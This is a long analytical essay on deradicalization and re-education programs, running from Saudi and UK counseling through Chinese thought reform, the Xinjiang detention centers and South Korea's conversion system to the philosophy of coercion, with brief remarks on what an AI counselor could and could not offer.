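Saudi and Singaporean counselors assume that false doctrine leads people to violence, so refuting it should lead them to give up violence. Starting in 2002, Yemen tested a simpler version of this idea. The judge Hamoud al-Hitar and a few other scholars debated groups of five to seven imprisoned militants. Many prisoners knew the relevant verses by heart, so the scholars disputed what the verses meant. According to Horgan and Braddock, prisoners who renounced violence after weeks of debate went free and received help finding work, so their renunciations are weak evidence that the debates persuaded them.

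If the theory is right, people who absorbed the doctrine casually should be easier to persuade than those who studied it for years. This fits Singapore's experience, where the less committed members changed and those with more than a decade in the movement apparently did not. But the veterans probably also had the oldest friendships in the movement and the most status to lose, so one would expect the same pattern if belonging mattered more than belief.

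A second theory starts from people's need to matter, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls the quest for significance. In his account, humiliation or failure makes a person feel worthless, and a violent group offers him a way to matter. Refuting his beliefs would leave that need unmet. Christensen made a similar argument about people who join extremist groups for friendship or excitement. Dean lists status, purpose, identity, meaning, belonging and justice among the things offenders gain from extremism, and observes that they can get all of these elsewhere. On this view, helping a Saudi graduate marry or find a job may do more than the exam, because it gives him a role that other people respect.

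The evidence for this theory is also ambiguous. *Identity Optionality and the Equal-Alternative Narrative Model* argues for meeting such needs instead of countering extremist narratives, and cites the Healthy Identity Intervention in support. Keane and colleagues found that its participants' intentions and skills improved on one measure, but their disillusionment showed no statistically significant change. People may therefore move away from offending before they lose faith in the cause. But the same measure also showed no significant change in identity, which the intervention was designed to address.

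The third theory is that the relationship comes first. Many militants believe that the authorities hate them, and a decent official is evidence against this. Nasir Abbas, a former Jemaah Islamiyah commander who later helped the Indonesian police talk to prisoners, recalled being disoriented when his captors did not torture him. A participant in the British programs told staff, "I thought you would be out to hurt me, not help me". Dean reports that ordinary kindness from prison officers, outside any session, had triggered change in several terrorist offenders. Trust can also make argument possible, because a prisoner is unlikely to take a cleric's reading of scripture seriously while he thinks the cleric is a spy.

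CNA's *Pathways to Change* (2026), which summarizes an Australian study of the Community Integration Support Program, also recommends training staff to build relationships and warns that people do not disengage steadily. A counselor who expects steady progress may mistake a setback for deceit and lose the trust he spent months building.

Believing that a participant has changed when he hasn't is worse than failing to recognize real change. Usman Khan took part in the Healthy Identity Intervention while in prison for a terrorist offense. In November 2019, less than a year after his release, he killed Jack Merritt and Saskia Jones at a conference in London. One attack cannot show how well a program works on average, but it does show that cooperation with staff is poor proof of change. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Lessons Learned from U.K. Efforts to Deradicalize Terror Offenders* draws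 a more hopeful lesson from the debate that followed, arguing that some mentors have worked effectively with terrorist offenders and deserve more support, since longer sentences only delay the threat.

Trust is probably the hardest part of these programs to reproduce in an AI system. Singapore's counselors had standing in their community independent of the government, yet detainees still called them puppets. A chatbot has no standing apart from the company or state that runs it. A user who distrusts that operator has reason to distrust the chatbot's arguments too, however well informed and patiently presented they are.

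Nobody can yet say how much each part of these programs contributes, because participants receive the parts together. A Saudi prisoner gets theology, a job and a friendly cleric, and his release depends on the result. Spaaij, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) say that the field lacks a robust theory of how its programs bring about change. The Healthy Identity Intervention does have an explicit theory, but Hall, Kenyon and Carter (2025) say in *Leaving Terrorism Behind* that it still needs to be tested. A useful test would give some participants practical support alone and others the same support with religious debate, then compare the two groups over several years.

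### The case for confronting the ideology

The best reason to argue about doctrine anyway is that a person who keeps the belief may return to violence. Boucek and colleagues make this argument, and they also think Islamist extremists may be particularly hard to deradicalize because they regard the tenets of their ideology as religious obligations. A job and a flat can make a man less inclined to fight, but if he still thinks God commands him to, he may feel guilty for staying at home, and a new war or a persuasive friend could send him back.

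They also argue that each militant who renounces the ideology makes it harder to recruit others, and that if enough do so, the ideology itself may be discredited. In their view, men who stop fighting without renouncing it have no such effect. Ramakrishna similarly suggested that former detainees in Singapore could convince Muslims who were still doubtful that the threat was real.

This is a good argument for challenging the belief that violence is a duty, but it doesn't follow that a program has to replace the rest of a person's religion or politics. A man can conclude that nothing permits him to kill civilians and still want an Islamic state, and Dean's approach would not try to change that goal. The Saudi course also teaches him whom to obey. That teaching may benefit the monarchy, but it needs a separate justification, because a man can reject terrorism without accepting the course's view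 of whom he should obey.

The argument is also much stronger for some people than for others. It applies to a prisoner who can explain which text obliges him to fight, but has little force for someone who swore an oath to please his friends, or who joined for the violence and picked up a few slogans. Arguing with such people about scripture may teach them a justification they never had. So it makes sense to find out first what a person believes and how much it matters to him, and to bring in a religious scholar only if doctrine is part of his motivation.

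### Two programs that few people joined

Counseling can only work if people take part. In September 2016 the French government opened a residential center in a château at Pontourny, in the Loire valley, for young adults who seemed to be radicalizing. It planned to open one in every region. Residents were to spend ten months there, wearing uniforms, taking lessons in citizenship and history, and seeing psychologists. The center had room for 25 people but never held more than nine, and none of them completed the course. By February 2017 it was empty, and in July the government closed it.

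Participation at the Pontourny center was voluntary, but little about it would have attracted someone who was not already worried about himself. He would have had to leave home for most of a year at the request of a state that suspected him, and accept in front of everyone he knew that he was a potential terrorist. People who call an exit program make comparable sacrifices because they want to leave a movement, but the people asked to go to Pontourny might not have thought they were in one.

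In 2016, Spain introduced a prison program for inmates held for jihadist terrorism, those recruiting others, and those who seemed open to recruitment. Here too, participation was voluntary, and few of the terrorism prisoners agreed to take part.

Britain's experience suggests some reasons why a prisoner might refuse. About a third of the people staff first approached for the Healthy Identity pilot declined, some on their lawyers' advice. Dean notes that an extremist identity can bring status and protection in a high-security prison, and that a man who gives it up risks intimidation. Merely agreeing to sessions could mark him as a traitor, even if his beliefs hadn't changed.

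An AI system would remove some of these obstacles. People could use it without moving into a château, and a prisoner could talk to it without other prisoners seeing him meet a counselor, though he would still want to know who reads the transcript. Governments can also attract participants by offering incentives, as Saudi Arabia does with release. Spain might have had more volunteers if it had done the same, but it would have had more trouble telling who had volunteered only to get out early.

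## Political re-education: detention until belief changes

In re-education, the authorities can keep a person locked up because he has not changed his mind, whereas a prisoner who turned down Spain's program just continued serving his sentence. Saudi Arabia and Singapore also hold some detainees who remain unpersuaded, but their programs are for people they suspect of militancy. China has twice attempted re-education on a far larger scale, across the whole country in the 1950s and among the Muslim minorities of Xinjiang from 2017. Xinjiang is the northwestern region where camp staff made Omir Bekali renounce his faith.

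### Thought reform in the 1950s

After taking power in 1949, the Communist Party began a program it called thought reform, which aimed to change how people thought in universities, offices, peasant organizations and prisons. In a 1942 speech, Mao Zedong had told party members to deal with wrong thinking as a doctor deals with appendicitis, by operating to save the patient. Prisons took names such as "hospitals for ideological reform". Party theorists held that everyone who had lived in the old society still carried its "ideological poisons", so a person could need treatment without having done anything wrong. The medical comparison also left little room for honest disagreement, because a person's insistence that he was well could be treated as a sign of illness.

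In 1951 the education ministry called together 3,000 professors and administrators from the Beijing and Tianjin area, and Premier Zhou Enlai lectured them for five hours on reforming themselves. Study groups then spread to universities throughout the country. Newspapers printed confessions in which scholars typically denounced their pasts, described how they were changing under the party's guidance, and admitted remaining faults that they promised to work on. One law professor addressed his undergraduates as "fellow students" and promised to learn from them.

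These details come from Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the best-known study of the program. Lifton, an American psychiatrist, spent 17 months in Hong Kong from January 1954. He interviewed 25 Western civilians, 13 of them missionaries, who had been through thought reform in Chinese prisons. He also interviewed 15 Chinese, mostly intellectuals who had been through it in universities or "revolutionary colleges". He usually met the Westerners soon after their release and spent 15 to 20 hours with each. Three or four years later he visited many of them in Europe and America.

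Lifton needed long interviews because his Chinese subjects tended to spend the first few sessions reciting anti-Communist clichés, which they assumed he wanted to hear. They described their real conflicts only after weeks or months. Some of these conflicts arose because the program had both appealed to them and frightened them. Many intellectuals had hated the previous government and welcomed the Communists, and officials presented reform to them as a patriotic act. Lifton found it very hard to say where encouragement ended and coercion began.

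### How the pressure worked in a cell

Lifton listed eight features of the environments in which thought reform takes place. The most basic is milieu control, his term for control of a person's surroundings. The authorities decide what someone can read, hear and say, and they try to influence even his private thoughts. Chinese prisons exerted this control mainly through a prisoner's cellmates. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) explains that the Soviet secret police traditionally isolated a prisoner, while the Chinese put him in a small group with prisoners who were further along in their reform, and he could not get away from them.

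Thought reform also used confession, which went far beyond admitting a particular offense. Prisoners confessed to crimes they had not committed. A confession could also harm others. Under duress, an Italian priest whom Lifton calls Father Luca wrote a letter to a young Chinese Catholic woman denouncing his own work for the church. The letter still troubled him years later. He sent her a gift through a traveler, but she refused it for her own safety. Someone who has denounced his work or his friends also has a motive to believe that they deserved it, because otherwise he must think of himself as a traitor.

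The authorities also controlled language by reducing complicated questions to short phrases that closed off further thought. In the prisons, any Westerner who was not a Communist was an "imperialist". The word easily fit a missionary who had scorned Chinese customs. If he had respected and learned from them, his captors called this a tactic to deceive people, so nothing he had done could count in his favor. The charge was partly true, because Western powers had forced treaties on China in the 19th century that protected missionaries and their converts. Many prisoners felt guilty about this history and spent years after their release working out how much of the blame was theirs.

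Edgar Schein, an American psychologist, organized these pressures into three stages, which he adapted from Kurt Lewin. In the first, unfreezing, the prisoner's old beliefs lose their support. He is exhausted and frightened, nobody around him agrees with him, and his cellmates criticize him all day. In the second, changing, he looks for relief and begins to adopt the standards of fellow prisoners who seem to have found it. If he once told a diplomat about food prices, for example, his cellmates would consider that spying, and he may come to agree that he was a spy. In the third, refreezing, the new beliefs become stable as he fits them into the rest of his outlook and the people around him confirm them.

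Changing prisoners' beliefs in this way requires no mysterious technique. Schein and colleagues called it "coercive persuasion", because the prisoners had heard real arguments in a situation they could not leave. They preferred this term to "brainwashing", which the journalist Edward Hunter had brought into English in 1950 and which many people took to mean a scientific method for emptying a mind and refilling it. They found no evidence for the popular claim that the Chinese or Soviet authorities had used Pavlov's work on conditioning.

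The three stages also suggest that a released prisoner will probably go back to something like his earlier views unless he made the new ones his own before he left. At home, he no longer has the cellmates and officials who confirmed his new beliefs, and he meets old friends who reject them.

### What was left years after release

That is largely what happened to the Westerners. Some arrived in Hong Kong insisting that they had been spies and that the Chinese government had treated them leniently. By the time of his follow-up, Lifton counted only one of the 25, a priest he calls Father Simon, as a truly successful convert. He had heard of one or two more among scores of other former prisoners. By then, most of the 25 spoke of Communism more harshly than they had before their arrest. Father Simon kept his new beliefs partly by denying that his captors had been brutal and by suppressing his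 own recent doubts.

Schein and colleagues interviewed 15 Americans three to five years after their return and found that a very small number still held beliefs they had adopted under coercion. The study cannot show how common such lasting changes were, because the researchers deliberately chose people who had either been strongly influenced or successfully resisted.

The follow-up interviews are not fully reliable either. A priest living in a Catholic community in Europe had good reason to profess hostility to Communism, just as he had had good reason to profess sympathy for it in prison. Some memories had also changed. A Belgian bishop said he had outwitted his captors at every turn, but Lifton knew from their earlier conversations that this was false. Lifton's long private interviews make it unlikely that many of the 25 were secretly converts, but they may not have become as hostile to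 Communism as they claimed.

Thought reform did have lasting effects of other kinds. One priest who gave rousing lectures about his imprisonment admitted that for months after his release, he had seen every staircase as a wonderful place to jump from. A German businessman introduced sessions of criticism and self-criticism at home to teach his family democracy. His children confessed to small sins at first, but soon said they had too much homework to attend. Many former prisoners also reported that they had become more confident and more sensitive to other people. Lifton thought this came from surviving an ordeal, so it is not evidence that the doctrine had persuaded them.

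These results apply to foreigners, many of whom had already opposed Communism and all of whom went home to societies that rejected it. A Chinese professor who stayed in Beijing was still surrounded by people who had to profess the new beliefs, and the party still controlled his career. Schein's stages suggest that the professor's new beliefs were more likely to last than the foreigners' were. Lifton's Chinese subjects can't confirm this, since they had left the mainland, often because they had reacted badly to thought reform. The number of people who stayed and were sincerely convinced is unknown.

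### Prisoners of the Korean War

Chinese forces also tried to indoctrinate the American soldiers they captured in Korea. Prisoners made propaganda broadcasts, and some confessed to waging germ warfare. The US military was so worried that it arranged for a psychiatrist to interview every one of the prisoners when they came home in 1953. Schein was among the psychologists who took part.

He concluded that the indoctrination had largely failed but that the control of behavior had worked. The Chinese had undermined the social structure of the prisoner group, and most of the collaboration that followed involved no change of ideology. A soldier who doesn't know which of his comrades is an informer has nobody to resist with, even if he rejects Marxism.

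Twenty-one American prisoners refused to go home after the Korean War. Some may have helped their captors and feared punishment in the United States, so even their refusal is not clear evidence of conversion. The war is therefore better evidence that captors can obtain broadcasts, signatures and confessions than that they can change prisoners' beliefs.

### How people entered the Xinjiang centers

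The Chinese government had real violence to respond to in Xinjiang. Riots in the regional capital in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, the country's ethnic majority. From 2013, members of the Uyghur minority killed dozens more in attacks on civilians in several cities. In *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (2019), China's State Council Information Office describes a network of residential centers as part of the response and lists three groups of trainees. The first had taken part in terrorism or extremism in ways too minor to be crimes. The second had committed offenses that caused no actual harm, and prosecutors had let them off because they repented and agreed to training. The third had served prison sentences but still seemed dangerous.

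Courts sent only people in the third group to the centers. The police could send people in the first group on their own authority. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, interviewed 26 people who had been in the centers or other facilities. Those who had been in the centers reported that police or other security officials usually took them there and gave them no choice. None ever had a lawyer, and nobody told them how long they would stay. Some later went through a kind of sentencing inside the center, often after months of detention, in which they had to choose their offenses from a list of more than 70. One man recalled that officials asked him to confess, but he did not know to what.

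Officials detained people for many ordinary, lawful acts. A leaked spreadsheet from one district covers 311 people and records reasons such as wearing a veil or beard, having too many children, or applying for a passport and then not leaving the country. Other detainees told OHCHR that the police had detained them for downloading WhatsApp or to fill a quota. Officials could also consult lists of supposed signs of extremism, which included everyday religious practices.

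Software chose many of the suspects. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained internal police bulletins about a system that collects data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and uses artificial intelligence to flag people as suspicious. In one week of June 2017, it produced 24,412 names. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to the camps and formally arrested 706. ICIJ's description of the bulletin includes no explanation of how officials could have examined the beliefs of so many people in a week. Officials gave several reasons why they had not detained the rest, including that they could not find some and that others had died.

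### The 2017 operating instructions

ICIJ also obtained the rules for running the centers, the Xinjiang Party Political and Legal Affairs Commission's *Opinions on further strengthening and standardizing vocational skills education and training centers* (2017). Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, signed them. The rules call detainees "students" but require guard posts, double-locked dormitory doors and cameras with no blind spots. Staff must "never allow escapes", and each detainee has a fixed bed, classroom seat and place in line.

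Students study Mandarin, law and job skills every day. Mandarin has priority, and teachers are to work "de-extremification" into the language lessons. Students take a small test every week, a larger one every month and a major one every season. Staff talk with each student individually to find out what he is thinking, and they promote "repentance and confession" so that students understand how criminal their past behavior was. If a student has a negative attitude or resists, several staff members take charge of him until they get results. This resembles the thought reform cells of the 1950s, except that officials do what cellmates did then.

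Each student receives separate scores for "ideological transformation", study and discipline, which staff add up every month. The scores directly affect rewards, punishments and family visits. They also help determine whether a student stays under strict supervision or moves to the least restrictive of three zones.

A student must meet five conditions to complete the program. His original problem must have become less serious, he must have spent at least a year in the center, and he must have reached the least restrictive zone. His total score and his separate scores, including the one for ideological transformation, must meet the standard, and there must be no other obstacle. A team under the center's party secretary then reviews his case, and officials check him against the surveillance system that flags suspects. If they find nothing new, the case goes through two higher levels of government.

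After the one-year minimum, a detainee takes another three to six months of job training before going home, so the shortest stay under the rules is about 15 months. Local officials and police must then keep him in sight for a year. But the former detainees who spoke to OHCHR had generally stayed between two and 18 months, so officials did not always apply the one-year minimum.

This system made a person's release depend partly on how officials judged his opinions. Staff could test his Mandarin and observe his discipline, but they had no comparable way to check his ideological transformation, and a detainee who understood the scoring had good reason to fake it.

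The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", but James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched the official templates completely. OHCHR used leaked documents only where they agreed with other evidence. Its interviews support the main features of the instructions, including the guards, the surveillance and the political study.

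### How many people the authorities detained

In 2018 a UN committee noted estimates ranging from tens of thousands of detainees to more than a million. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) later estimated that the authorities held more than 12 percent of Uyghur adults in 2017 and 2018. The study uses files that an anonymous hacker took from police computers in two counties. Spreadsheets from one county, Konasheher, list about 286,000 people, almost its whole population, and record who was in a re-education camp, a detention center or a prison. These detainees made up 12.3 to 12.7 percent of adults from the county's non-Han ethnic groups.

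The figure therefore describes one county, and it includes ordinary prisoners and people awaiting trial as well as those in re-education. Konasheher is in Kashgar Prefecture, one of the areas where the government considered extremism worst, so the rate there may have been higher than in Xinjiang as a whole. Multiplying the county's rate by the region's Uyghur population would not give a reliable count.

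The files are probably genuine. Zenz compared them with earlier leaks, matched detainees' ID numbers across files, and checked photographs against satellite images and camera data. He acknowledged that someone could plant forgeries to discredit research on Xinjiang, but argued that only the Chinese state could have produced so much material of this kind. The files include more than 5,000 photographs of people the police brought in, and he could confirm that 2,884 of them were detained.

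OHCHR also cites an estimate that 10 to 20 percent of minority adults in several counties and townships were in some form of detention. That range rests mainly on Zenz's earlier papers, so it is not independent confirmation. The office could not confirm a total, but it concluded that the centers had held a substantial proportion of Xinjiang's Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim minorities. The government has never published a number, and it told the UN committee that it could not give one because people were always coming and going.

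### The UN findings and China's reply

OHCHR based its assessment on 40 interviews, Chinese laws and official statements, satellite images and leaked files. It concluded that arbitrary detention took place on a large scale, at least from 2017 to 2019. Two-thirds of the 26 former detainees reported treatment that would amount to torture or other abuse, in the centers or on the way to them. Some described being beaten with electric batons while strapped to a metal chair, and others described long solitary confinement. Nearly all had received injections or pills without a proper explanation. OHCHR also found reports of rape credible but could not tell how widespread sexual violence was. It concluded that the detentions "may constitute" crimes against humanity.

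Few detainees were able to speak to the UN, and the people interviewed were not a random sample, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate what share of detainees suffered each abuse. But the former detainees had been held in facilities in eight areas and gave consistent accounts, which is strong evidence that the abuses were not confined to a few centers.

The government maintains that the centers were lawful schools. In its 2019 white paper, it denied that they restricted anyone's freedom or tried to change anyone's religion. That December, Shohrat Zakir, the head of Xinjiang's government, announced that all the trainees had graduated. China answered the UN assessment with a 131-page report. According to the Macau Daily Times' *Human rights*, the report contains a long chronology of extremist activity and accuses "anti-China forces" in the West of using the Uyghurs to destabilize Xinjiang.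 Al Jazeera's *UN, China present opposed reports on Uighurs in Xinjiang* quotes the report as saying the courses included "psychological correction" to help trainees "change their mindset".

The claim that the centers were lawful is weak even if we accept the government's dates. Officials began sending large numbers of people to them in April 2017, but Xinjiang did not amend its regulations to authorize them until October 2018. None of the former detainees who spoke to OHCHR had been able to go home even for a visit, so it is implausible that people could leave when they liked. Trainees may not take part in religious activities while they are in the centers, according to the white paper itself. The government distinguishes extremism from lawful religion, but this distinction protects few believers if a veil or a beard can count as extremism.

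The claim that everyone had graduated is harder to check. In 2022 OHCHR could not confirm that the centers had closed, and it noted that the laws behind them remained in force. VOA (2024) reported that the office still saw "many problematic laws and policies" in Xinjiang two years later. The government published another white paper in September 2025. *Xinjiang in its most prosperous period ever*, a summary of the paper by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, highlights more than 4 trillion yuan in government spending since 2012, as well as new railways, highways and air routes. These figures, which may well be accurate, don't show whether former trainees are free.

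Closing the centers would not have freed everyone, because the authorities were also using prisons. In 2017 Xinjiang's courts sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more, about ten times as many as the year before. The published figures do not show how many of these cases involved terrorism or extremism. Anyone who began a ten-year sentence that year is still in prison in December 2026, unless released early.

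### Obedience, professed belief and actual belief

Re-education can make people obey, make them profess new beliefs, or change what they actually believe. There is very strong evidence that it produces obedience. Prisoners in Korea collaborated without becoming Communists, and detainees in Xinjiang sang patriotic songs every day until their throats hurt. The authorities in Xinjiang seem to have doubted that this obedience would last without surveillance, since they planned to watch people for a year after they had supposedly been transformed.

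The evidence that detention changes what people profess to believe is nearly as strong. Chinese professors denounced their life's work in newspapers, and released Americans declared themselves spies. South Korea long pressed political prisoners to sign statements renouncing communism. In Xinjiang, promotional videos showed trainees saying they were grateful for their education, but former detainees told OHCHR that guards had ordered them to be positive in front of visitors. Before a foreign delegation arrived, staff told one detainee to claim that they went home every night. Some detainees had to sign a promise of silence before their release. Praise given under such conditions doesn't show what people believed.

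Evidence of lasting changes in belief is much weaker. Such changes did occur in the 1950s, but they were rare among the foreigners researchers could follow. There is no good evidence either way for Xinjiang. Former detainees who have spoken abroad were plainly not won over, but people who were won over would be less likely to leave or to criticize the program. *Xinjiang training centers a success in fight against terrorism* (Cui, 2019) reports the official claim that the "vast majority" of trainees had freed their minds from extremism. When officials calculate such rates, they rely on the judgment of the people running the program.

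The government also says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since 2016. If so, this benefits people who might have been killed, but it doesn't show that anyone changed his mind. Mass detention, checkpoints and constant surveillance could have stopped attacks even if every detainee had kept his beliefs.

Many detainees may never have held the beliefs that the centers were supposed to remove. Someone detained for downloading WhatsApp could meet every standard for ideological transformation on the day he arrived, and officials might later count him as a success without having deradicalized him. The centers also tried to remove ordinary faith, but staff do not seem to have trusted their lessons to do so. Former detainees described being ordered to take turns staying awake for two hours each night to make sure that nobody in the room was praying.

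## Consent, inducement and coercion

The pressure in the Xinjiang centers is plainly coercive. Many programs use milder inducements, such as a better cell or earlier release, and their staff can say that a prisoner who accepts has made his own choice. In *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, considered a system that relied partly on such inducements. Kang Yong-ju, a South Korean medical student who denied being a communist, spent 13 years in solitary confinement after refusing to renounce communism.

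### South Korea's conversion system

South Korea's system for converting leftist prisoners had its origins in Japanese colonial rule. As Kim (2025) explains in *South Korea's Conversion Policy against Leftist Prisoners*, prosecutors under a 1925 Japanese law could suspend charges against communists and Korean nationalists who showed they had reformed their ideas. Japanese-trained officials revived the practice after South Korea was founded in 1948.

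According to Amnesty International's *"Unconverted" Political Prisoners* (1992), a prisoner who wanted to convert had to write a statement explaining how he had become a communist, what he had done for the cause, why he wanted to give it up and what he planned to do next. A committee of prison officials then decided whether the conversion was genuine. Prisoners who had not converted reportedly could not work, watch television, attend worship, exchange letters regularly or see visitors without a guard present. They also had no access to the ordinary parole system.

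Earlier governments had relied more on violence. In 1973 the Ministry of Justice formed a task force of intelligence agents, police officers and violent inmates. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the number of unconverted prisoners fell from around 400 to just over 200 by 1975. Kim counts 77 officially recorded deaths connected with the conversion effort between 1966 and 1989, with causes including torture, suicide, hunger strikes and force-feeding. Amnesty International reported that by 1992 the main pressure was psychological and included the denial of parole.

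Kang had opposed the military regime of the 1980s. He handed out pamphlets and illegally visited North Korea. Intelligence agents arrested him without a warrant in July 1985 and interrogated him for 36 days, and he says he confessed under torture to spying. A Seoul court relied on the confession, treated his distribution of dissident publications as espionage, and sentenced him to life in prison.

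In 1992 Kang and 41 other prisoners asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the conversion system. The court ruled that they had missed the deadline, which was 180 days after a new prison regulation took effect. The government abolished the system in June 1998 and began asking prisoners to sign an oath to obey the law instead. That August it freed many political prisoners in an amnesty, but not Kang, because he refused to sign. Amnesty International's *Prisoner of Conscience* (1999) quotes his letter to his mother: "I couldn't accept that I have to show my inner thoughts to the authorities". He went free in February 1999 under another amnesty.

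### South Korea's defense and the ruling

South Korea told the Committee that Kang was a North Korean agent who had received a fair trial, and that freedom of expression does not protect spying. It also argued that his complaint was moot because he was free and the conversion system was gone. The new oath, it said, only asked prisoners to promise to obey the law, and nobody was compelled to take it. In its *Comments by the Republic of Korea on the concluding observations* (2000), the government called the oath "a reference" for decisions about release and pointed out that an amnesty in August 1999 had freed 49 people convicted under the National Security Law who had refused to sign.

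Those releases show that a prisoner who refused the oath could still be freed. But an official who uses the oath as a reference presumably gives it some weight, and Kang's refusal had kept him in jail six months longer.

The UN Human Rights Committee ruled for Kang in July 2003. It found that the conversion system was coercive and that the authorities had applied it in a discriminatory way to change prisoners' political opinions, "by offering inducements of preferential treatment within prison" and better chances of parole. South Korea had not shown that this was necessary for any purpose for which the Covenant permits restrictions, so the system violated freedom of thought, conscience and religion and the right to hold opinions, both read together with the ban on discrimination. The Committee did not review Kang's conviction or the alleged torture, because both came before South Korea joined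 the complaints procedure in 1990.

The Committee separately found that Kang's 13 years in solitary confinement, apparently based only on his presumed opinions, violated his dignity and the rule that imprisonment should aim at reform and rehabilitation. It also found that South Korea owed him compensation.

More surprisingly, the Committee held that the later oath preserved the coercive nature of the old system, even though a promise to obey the law concerns behavior, and people on parole everywhere have to obey the law. The decision covers this in a single clause, but the Committee's 1999 observations on South Korea, which Kang cited, give fuller reasons. The authorities demanded the oath particularly from people convicted under the National Security Law, which was itself incompatible with the Covenant. The courts had convicted Kang partly for talking to other critics of the regime, so he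 would have been promising to respect a law that punished him for doing so. An oath that applied to every parolee, under laws that punished only real crimes, would not have had this defect.

### The ban on coercion in Article 18(2)

Kang also relied on Article 18(2) of the Covenant, which prohibits coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice. In its *General comment No. 22* (1993), the Committee had interpreted this ban broadly. It covers threats of force or criminal penalties meant to make people recant, and policies with the same intention or effect, such as restricting access to education, medical care or employment. The ban protects political beliefs as well as religious ones, and governments may not limit this protection for any reason.

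Yet the Committee treated the conversion system as a restriction on expressing beliefs and asked whether South Korea had justified it, rather than basing its ruling on Article 18(2). Another government could therefore still argue that a similar system is necessary, an argument that a finding under Article 18(2) would have ruled out. There is little other case law to settle the question. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, describes Kang's case as possibly the only one in which the Committee had considered freedom of thought when a complainant invoked it.

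Shaheed also notes that the Covenant's drafters did not intend "coercion" to include moral or intellectual persuasion. A cleric may therefore argue with a prisoner about scripture. The legal problem arises when something the prisoner needs depends on the outcome.

### How to tell an offer from a threat

*Coercive Wage Offers* explains that many 20th-century philosophers thought only threats, not offers, can coerce. On that view, the Committee seems to contradict itself when it calls a system of inducements coercive. There is no contradiction if some of the things officials call inducements are really threats.

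Philosophers usually distinguish offers from threats using a baseline, the situation a person would be in if nobody had made the proposal. A proposal is an offer if refusing it leaves the person at the baseline, and a threat if refusing it leaves them worse off than that.

It is hard to choose the baseline for judging whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. Robert Nozick, in his 1969 essay "Coercion", imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and then proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with what the slave is morally entitled to, which is not to be beaten at all. Nozick thought that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

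Alan Wertheimer relied more directly on entitlement. In *Coercion* (1987), he argued that a proposal coerces someone if it would leave them worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable alternative to accepting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he also thought that several baselines for judging whether someone is worse off can be useful, depending on what is at issue.

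In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) objects to making coercion an essentially moral concept, because people who disagree about rights will then disagree about who has been coerced. He proposes asking whether the person making the offer is also keeping the recipient out of a situation the recipient would prefer. This test works well for some bargains between employers and workers, but a prison always keeps people out of a situation they would prefer, so even a rule that a parolee must stay away from his victim would look coercive. It is therefore hard to judge whether an offer to a prisoner is coercive without asking what the prisoner is entitled to.

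Suppose a country's prisoners serve 12-year sentences, and those who behave well normally get parole after eight years. The government is considering two programs for prisoners with extremist beliefs.

| | If he agrees | If he refuses | Cost of refusing, compared with ordinary parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bonus for taking a course** | Home after 7 years | Home after 8 years | None |
| **Parole withheld until he renounces his beliefs** | Home after 8 years | Home after 12 years | 4 more years in prison |

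Only the bonus program gives a prisoner something extra. The other takes away the parole he would otherwise have had and restores it only if he changes his beliefs. Officials could describe both as early release, since everyone who agrees gets out before his sentence ends.

South Korea's system was of the second kind. According to Amnesty International, prisoners serving life usually got out after 16 to 18 years, but at least 30 unconverted prisoners had served more than 20 years, and two had served more than 40. Treatment inside the prison followed a similar pattern. The Korea Times (2011) reports that signing the conversion documents entitled a prisoner to "basic privileges", so he gained largely what other prisoners already had. If Kang was innocent, even the ordinary parole date was too low a baseline, because he should not have been in prison at all.

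A prisoner can have a right to a parole decision made on relevant grounds even if, as a government might argue, nobody has a right to parole itself. A parole board may consider a prisoner's beliefs when judging whether he is likely to help with an attack. But it should also consider his age, his conduct and what he actually did, and it should treat prisoners who pose the same risk alike, whatever their politics. South Korean law directed the parole authorities to examine whether a prisoner had converted, which is a different question from whether he was likely to help with an attack.

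If nearly everyone accepts the bonus, officials may start to think of seven years as the normal term, and a prisoner who serves eight will look as though he is being punished. The bonus is also harder to defend if it goes only to prisoners who profess the official view. Two men who have behaved equally well would then go home a year apart because of their opinions. The government would be discriminating against the man who stays longer, even though it has not coerced him, and discrimination was central to the ruling in Kang's case. Saudi-style help with finding work or marrying is easier to defend, as long as turning it down does not delay a man's release.

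### Locke and Proast on whether force can change beliefs

John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that force cannot change beliefs, even when a government admits to using it and says it is for the prisoner's own good. A ruler's tools are outward penalties such as fines and prison, while true religion consists in the inward persuasion of the mind. A person cannot decide to believe something to avoid a fine, so force produces only hypocrites, whose souls are not saved by pretending to believe.

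South Korea's experience partly supports Locke. Kim estimates that about 60 percent of unconverted prisoners gave in between 1973 and 1975, the most violent years, but he concludes that the policy failed to destroy prisoners' convictions and in many cases strengthened them. He relies partly on interviews with men who held out, so his evidence is weaker on what those who gave in came to believe.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, answered Locke in 1690. He agreed that a penalty cannot by itself convince anyone, but he thought that many people cling to errors out of habit or prejudice and refuse to listen to the other side. He argued that moderate penalties could help "indirectly and at a distance" by making these people consider arguments that might then convince them.

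Locke replied that the penalties Proast defended fell on people who dissented from the Church of England, not on people who failed to think. A dissenter who had studied the question for years still faced penalties, while a churchgoer who had never examined his faith faced none. Locke also pointed out that every ruler believes his own religion is true, so if rulers may use force for the truth, each will use it for whatever he believes.

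In his 1988 essay "Locke: Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution", the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron concluded that Proast had found a fatal gap in Locke's main argument. We cannot choose our beliefs directly, but what we read and hear affects them. A government can control both by compelling people to attend lectures or banning books that contradict its views, and some of the resulting beliefs will be sincere.

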